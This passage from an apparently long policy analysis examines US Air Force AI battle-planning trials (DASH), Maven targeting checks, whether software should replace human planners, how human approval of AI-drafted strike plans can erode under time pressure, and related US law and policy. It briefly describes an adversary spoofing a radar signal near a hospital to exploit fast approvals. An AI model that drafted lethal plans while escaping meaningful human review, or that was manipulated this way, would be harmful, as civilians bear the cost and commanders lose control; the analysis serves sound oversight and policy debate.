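Central Command has meanwhile changed how it checks targets. Together with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, it made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more publicly available information and follow stricter procedures for reviewing planned targets. Pentagon officials say people still decide whether to strike. Maven can't correct the military's official databases by itself, so an outdated entry stays until a person changes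 it.

The military does not appear to have published any results for the new checks, but a calculation with invented rates shows what they might achieve. Suppose 1% of 13,000 targets, or 130, have dangerously outdated entries, and the software flags 80% of these and mistakenly flags 5% of the other targets. Analysts would have to investigate about 750 targets, or 20 a day over 38 days, which is far more practical than investigating all 13,000 again. The software would still fail to flag 26 of the outdated entries.

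Better planning software would probably not have prevented the strike on the school. If a database lists a school as a military building, a plan to attack it can have a suitable missile, a safe route and enough fuel, and evaluators who see only the same data would call it valid. DASH 3 could not reveal this kind of error because its briefing did not describe a real place against which it could be checked. A planning tool could help by showing when someone last confirmed what each target was.

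Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that harm to civilians often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis said that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make such errors happen faster, and that militaries need to check the effects of their strikes to learn whether a tool is helping. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm. The DASH trials' rules of engagement may have covered some of these concerns, but the published results do not include the number of plans that would have endangered civilians.

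### No reported use of the DASH tools

The accounts of the Iran campaign do not mention any tool from the DASH trials, which fits Ohlund's view that the DASH 3 tools were not ready for operational use.

Two articles could suggest that the Air Force already uses AI battle-planning tools in operations, but neither shows that it does. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) lists AI-generated courses of action for battle management among the things the service "is deploying". However, it names no unit that uses such a tool, and a picture caption describes the Air Force as experimenting with AI for combat. Seck's report on Conley's testimony links to The War Zone's article on DASH 2 from a passage about AI that helps analysts process video and other data, which is a different job from matching weapons to targets. Conley's quoted remarks do not refer to DASH.

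The Air Force could be using one of the tools on a secret network without announcing it. A tool might also reach crews through Maven, which can work with other companies' software. In examples Palantir published in March 2026, Maven took in detections from outside AI systems and drone sensors, and a language model then answered questions about them or recommended what to do next.

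## The dispute over whether AI should replace human planners

Few outsiders have commented publicly on the DASH trials, and those who have mostly see the tools as assistants, as the Air Force does. In ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force’s Fastest Combat Weapon Isn’t a Jet, It’s AI* (2026), the geopolitical analyst Irina Tsukerman compared the machines in DASH 3 to "extremely fast, tireless assistants". She said that "the machine does not command" and that people judge the options, choose among them and take responsibility.

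A Royal Australian Air Force education page similarly concludes that DASH 2 sped up decisions "without replacing operator judgment". But the organizers had designed the trial to have operators make the decisions, so it could not show whether software could have made them instead.

No military journal or research institute appears to have published a detailed analysis of the DASH results. The wider dispute is mostly about weapons that choose their own targets, or about military AI in general. Its arguments apply only partly to planning software, because a plan harms nobody until someone carries it out.

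### Automating most of the planning

Some analysts think people will soon be too slow to direct a battle in detail. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande come closest to arguing for automated planning in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026. They point out that Russian and Ukrainian forces typically need three to six people to hit one target with a small piloted drone, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. They argue that only software can coordinate forces of that size, because people will be unable to keep up with the amount of data and the pace of decisions.

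Bondar and Mande expect this software to assign tasks and keep aircraft out of each other's way. Eventually it would make decisions along the whole kill chain, from detecting a target to choosing and using a weapon. This would give the software a larger role than producing plans for people to approve. But they do not call for dismissing planning staffs. They want the military to try out autonomy in its own exercises first and study where the software fails, and they expect its users to remain "the difference-makers".

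Much of the labor they describe is flying drones and watching their video rather than planning. A problem like the drifting ship in DASH 3 involves a handful of aircraft, so a staff is unlikely to run out of people to plan for it. The case for automated planning is much stronger for a battle with thousands of drones, but none of the published DASH scenarios seems to have included one.

DASH 3 supports this position in one respect, because a reviewer who often replaced the best tool's plans would probably make the results worse.

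### The Air Force's position

The Air Force wants software to draft plans and people to choose among them, but its officers give different reasons for keeping a person in charge. After DASH 2, Claude told Breaking Defense that a person would need to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" because some of the plans might not be viable. That reason would no longer hold if the tools became more reliable than the people checking them.

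Claude gave The War Zone another reason for keeping humans involved, which would still apply if the algorithms improved. Even with a lot of automation, he said, there would have to be "a human to decide this is the right thing to do".

Finney told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". But Finney spoke as the commander of a battle lab, and a future defense secretary could decide otherwise.

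Ohlund expects the work to help future leaders understand "the moral and ethical lines" and decide where to limit what the machines do. This is sensible up to a point, since it is hard to limit a tool before knowing what it can do. But the Air Force has mainly reported speed, number of options and validity, none of which shows where a moral line should be. Limits also become harder to impose once crews rely on a tool and the service has paid for it.

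Capt. Dennis Williams, a Canadian officer who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". Whether it does depends on how crews use the time saved. If a tool drafts a plan in two minutes instead of 19, a crew can spend the other 17 minutes examining the plan or having the tool draft eight more. After DASH 2, Ohlund looked forward to carrying out several kill chains at once, which would use up much of the time saved.

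### The case for limits

People who want to restrict military AI seldom mention battle-planning software, but some of their arguments apply to it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake during a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, and Ramos authorized the platoon to fire. It fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

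Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor reports might have changed the outcome in this story, but objects to letting a machine make the decision, because AI "computes; it does not judge". A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behavior to tell which.

Ramos limits the argument to close combat on the ground and thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. Protecting a drifting frigate is close to the cases Ramos would allow. The truck with the missile launcher is a harder case because it is driving toward a village.

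Other critics make legal arguments. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that international law governs human decisions but does not cover those of machines. His main example is a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine after AI identified the targets. The law applies more easily to a plan that an officer approves, because a person has made a decision.

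The law of armed conflict also covers planning. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Britain and Canada, whose personnel took part in DASH 3, have ratified the protocol. The United States has not, although it accepts similar rules.

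If software writes the plan, the officer who approves it may be the only person left to carry out these duties. An officer with two minutes to approve a strike near a village can't verify much.

Commanders have always relied on other people's work rather than personally checking every fuel figure or photograph. They remain responsible for having a competent staff and could be equally responsible for choosing a well-tested tool. Software may even make it possible to check more, for example by flagging old intelligence about a building. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a plan avoids one village and passes close to another, and can remove an officer who was careless. With software, the fault may lie with a developer who has never heard of the operation. Commanders would need at least a record of the data and assumptions behind each plan.

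### A task, a post and a commander

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "replace", because software can take over a task without taking over anyone's whole job. DASH 3 tested generating courses of action, and the best tool did this better than the operators under the trial's conditions. A battle manager's job includes much more, such as setting priorities, passing orders by radio and following the strike. Ohlund was talking about the tools as they were at the time when he told Breaking Defense that none of them could replace human planners on its own. Other programs could later take over the remaining 12 steps.

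Software can also shrink a staff without taking over anyone's whole job. Suppose six planners each spend half their time building courses of action, and a tool cuts that part of their work by 80%. Their total work would fall by 40%, to 3.6 full-time jobs, which four planners could do. An officer could truthfully say that the AI had not replaced any of the four, even though two posts had been cut. The Air Force could instead keep all six and have them check plans more carefully. It has not announced how the tools would affect the size of its staffs.

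Replacing a commander would mean giving software the authority to accept risks and order attacks. No official quoted about DASH proposes this. Finney rejects it, and so does Claude, at least for now. Part of a commander's job can still pass to software without anyone intending it. For example, if a developer has set the minimum distance from a village at 500 meters, the commander may see only plans that reflect that choice.

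One can therefore consistently want software to do the task while keeping most of the jobs and leaving the commander's authority unchanged, which is roughly the Air Force's position. Critics doubt that this arrangement would last once the software became much faster than the people working with it.

### Whether a valid plan is a good one

The DASH 3 evaluators judged whether plans were usable, but a commander also has to decide whether a usable plan is worth the risks and losses. Before DASH 3, Ohlund said he wanted the machines to "help illuminate risk, opportunity gain/loss, material gain/loss". Software can do much of this, as the choice between the frigate and the convoy shows.

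Suppose that moving the destroyer from the convoy to the frigate raises the frigate's chance of survival from 80% to 95% and lowers the convoy's from 98% to 90%. Let *F* and *C* be the values that the commander places on the frigate and the convoy. Moving the destroyer is worthwhile if

0.15*F* > 0.08*C*,

or if the frigate is worth more than about 53% as much as the convoy. A tool can work out this threshold in an instant. It can't know how badly the general needs the convoy's cargo next week unless someone has told it.

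Supporters of automation can reply that the commander should state such priorities in advance. The software would then apply them to every plan, while a tired staff might forget them. This works for choices the commander could foresee, but less well if a late report shows that one of the convoy's ships has picked up 300 refugees, to whom nobody had thought to assign a value.

A person might overlook the refugees too. The operators in DASH 3 often forgot parts of a 20-page briefing, so people don't always consider everything they could. The Air Force's arrangement makes the most sense if the software tracks the numbers and the person has enough time to think about factors the numbers don't include.

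### Approving plans for many problems at once

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced thousands of solutions in an hour, seemingly far more than anyone could review. Ohlund says the software explores many courses of action, but the crew carries out only some of them. A crew therefore has to check only the plans it might use.

This answer is weaker if the number of problems also grows. Suppose an officer needs three minutes to check a plan properly and can approve 20 an hour. If the software finds 60 targets an hour and drafts a plan for each, the officer can either leave 40 plans waiting or check each one in a minute. Two more officers could check the rest properly, but staffing would then have to grow with the software's output, and the pressure to shorten the checks will be strong.

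Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that systems that reduce people's mental workload can also encourage them to leave too much judgment to machines. It still regards AI as valuable because AI makes messy data usable and can improve the tools people use to make decisions.

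Commanders could keep up by approving rules instead of individual plans. A commander might approve in advance all strikes on missile launchers more than five kilometers from a village, and personally review only the other strikes. The commander would then have more time for the difficult cases, and might judge them better than an officer who has to approve one plan a minute.

However, this arrangement would conflict with the Air Force's statement that a person will always decide on each attack. It also relies on the software to recognize the difficult cases. If a village is missing from its map, the software treats a strike nearby as routine and never refers it to the commander.

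### What a staff learns by planning

Dwight Eisenhower said in 1957 that plans are worthless but planning is everything. A crew that builds its own plan for the frigate learns that the first pair of fighters needs the tanker two hours and 20 minutes after the start. If the tanker has to turn back, that crew immediately knows which part of the plan will fail and when, while a crew that only approved the plan may have to work this out first.

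But the tool can write a new plan in under a minute, probably faster than the crew could repair the old one. It can also list the reasons for a plan, as some of the tools in DASH 2 did. A crew that spends 15 minutes comparing and questioning several plans may well understand the problem better than one that spends 19 minutes on the fuel arithmetic of a single plan. Nguyen's description of the AI's output as a starting point suggests that some operators used it this way.

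The tool can't help a crew replan if jamming has cut them off from the software. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarizes Michael Brode's 2025 thesis on this problem, *Battle Management Automation*. Brode argues that operators should train both with and without automation, so that they know when to override it and can carry on if it fails. He also wants a person to complete the kill chain. Training both ways would preserve much of what planners now learn on the job, though it would take up some of the time the tools save.

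Eisenhower's point probably matters less to a battle manager with 15 minutes to stop a launcher than to a staff that spends weeks preparing a campaign. The battle manager needs a workable plan right away and may never use it again, whereas the campaign staff will have to change its plan many times. The people who argued over the first version will know the reasons behind it.

### Whether a faster opponent forces the choice

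Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. Their account of Russia is not entirely consistent. They write in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, although Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Their evidence also concerns drones and the software that coordinates them, so it does not show that Russian staffs plan air operations faster than American ones.

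Speed matters most when the opponent sets the deadline. A careful plan is useless if the crew finishes it after a launcher has reached a village, and the crew has even less time if missiles are already on their way. But an attacker usually chooses when to strike a building and can often spend another hour checking what is inside. An air force could reasonably let software do more of the planning against a moving launcher than against a building.

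An opponent can also exploit a fast process. Sen. Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in a June letter how it was balancing rapid adoption of AI with preventing foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. For example, an enemy who knew that American crews approved plans within a minute could place a fake radar transmitter next to a hospital. A slower crew might have time to notice that the signal had appeared only that morning. Software that compares many sensors might detect this too, but only if its developers had prepared it for such tricks.

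If both sides automate their planning, each gains less than it hoped, because the other is faster too. Both also have less time to correct mistakes or call off an attack. In a crisis between nuclear powers this could be very dangerous, since leaders sometimes need to slow events down. But neither side can easily slow down alone, and supporters of automation can fairly argue that American restraint would not bind Russia or China.

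A treaty might bind all of them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz urged the governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 to act decisively on whether to negotiate one on autonomous weapons. But even a strict treaty might not cover software that drafts plans for a person to approve, and inspectors would find it very hard to tell how long an officer had spent approving a plan.

### What US policy requires

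The main U.S. rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. As Bondar and Mande explain, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A tool that drafts a plan and waits for approval does not engage targets, so it appears to fall outside this definition.

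The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision, after a news outlet had described such a requirement as official policy. Finney's promise that a person will always decide therefore goes further than the directive.

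Bondar and Mande want more automation, and they also want the directive to cover more software. They would treat a program that selects targets and commands weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The DASH tools would still fall outside this wider definition as long as a person had to approve each plan, but they could come under it if the Air Force let them order strikes on their own under rules a commander had approved in advance.

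The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the current directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

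The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. It does not mention battle management or planning software.

Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the passage that makes commanders "responsible and accountable" is about free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not specify who is responsible for a faulty battle plan, so existing military law would have to decide that. Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum.

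Other Pentagon documents give AI a larger role in planning and targeting. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. In April the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows greater use of AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

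The government and its suppliers also disagree about who may limit military use of AI. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the June memorandum is meant to prevent any supplier from disabling a system the military depends on (The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*).

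Congress may add its own rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise the systems, step in and shut them down. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records could help investigators find out whether a bad plan came from old data, a software fault or a hurried approval.

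The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would have the department's operational testing office make sure the systems work against enemies who adapt, which the published DASH results do not show. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

One provision of the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the bill's AI provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The bill does not specify what the human judgment would consist of. An officer who spends ten minutes questioning a plan would presumably meet the requirement, but one who approves it after a glance might too.
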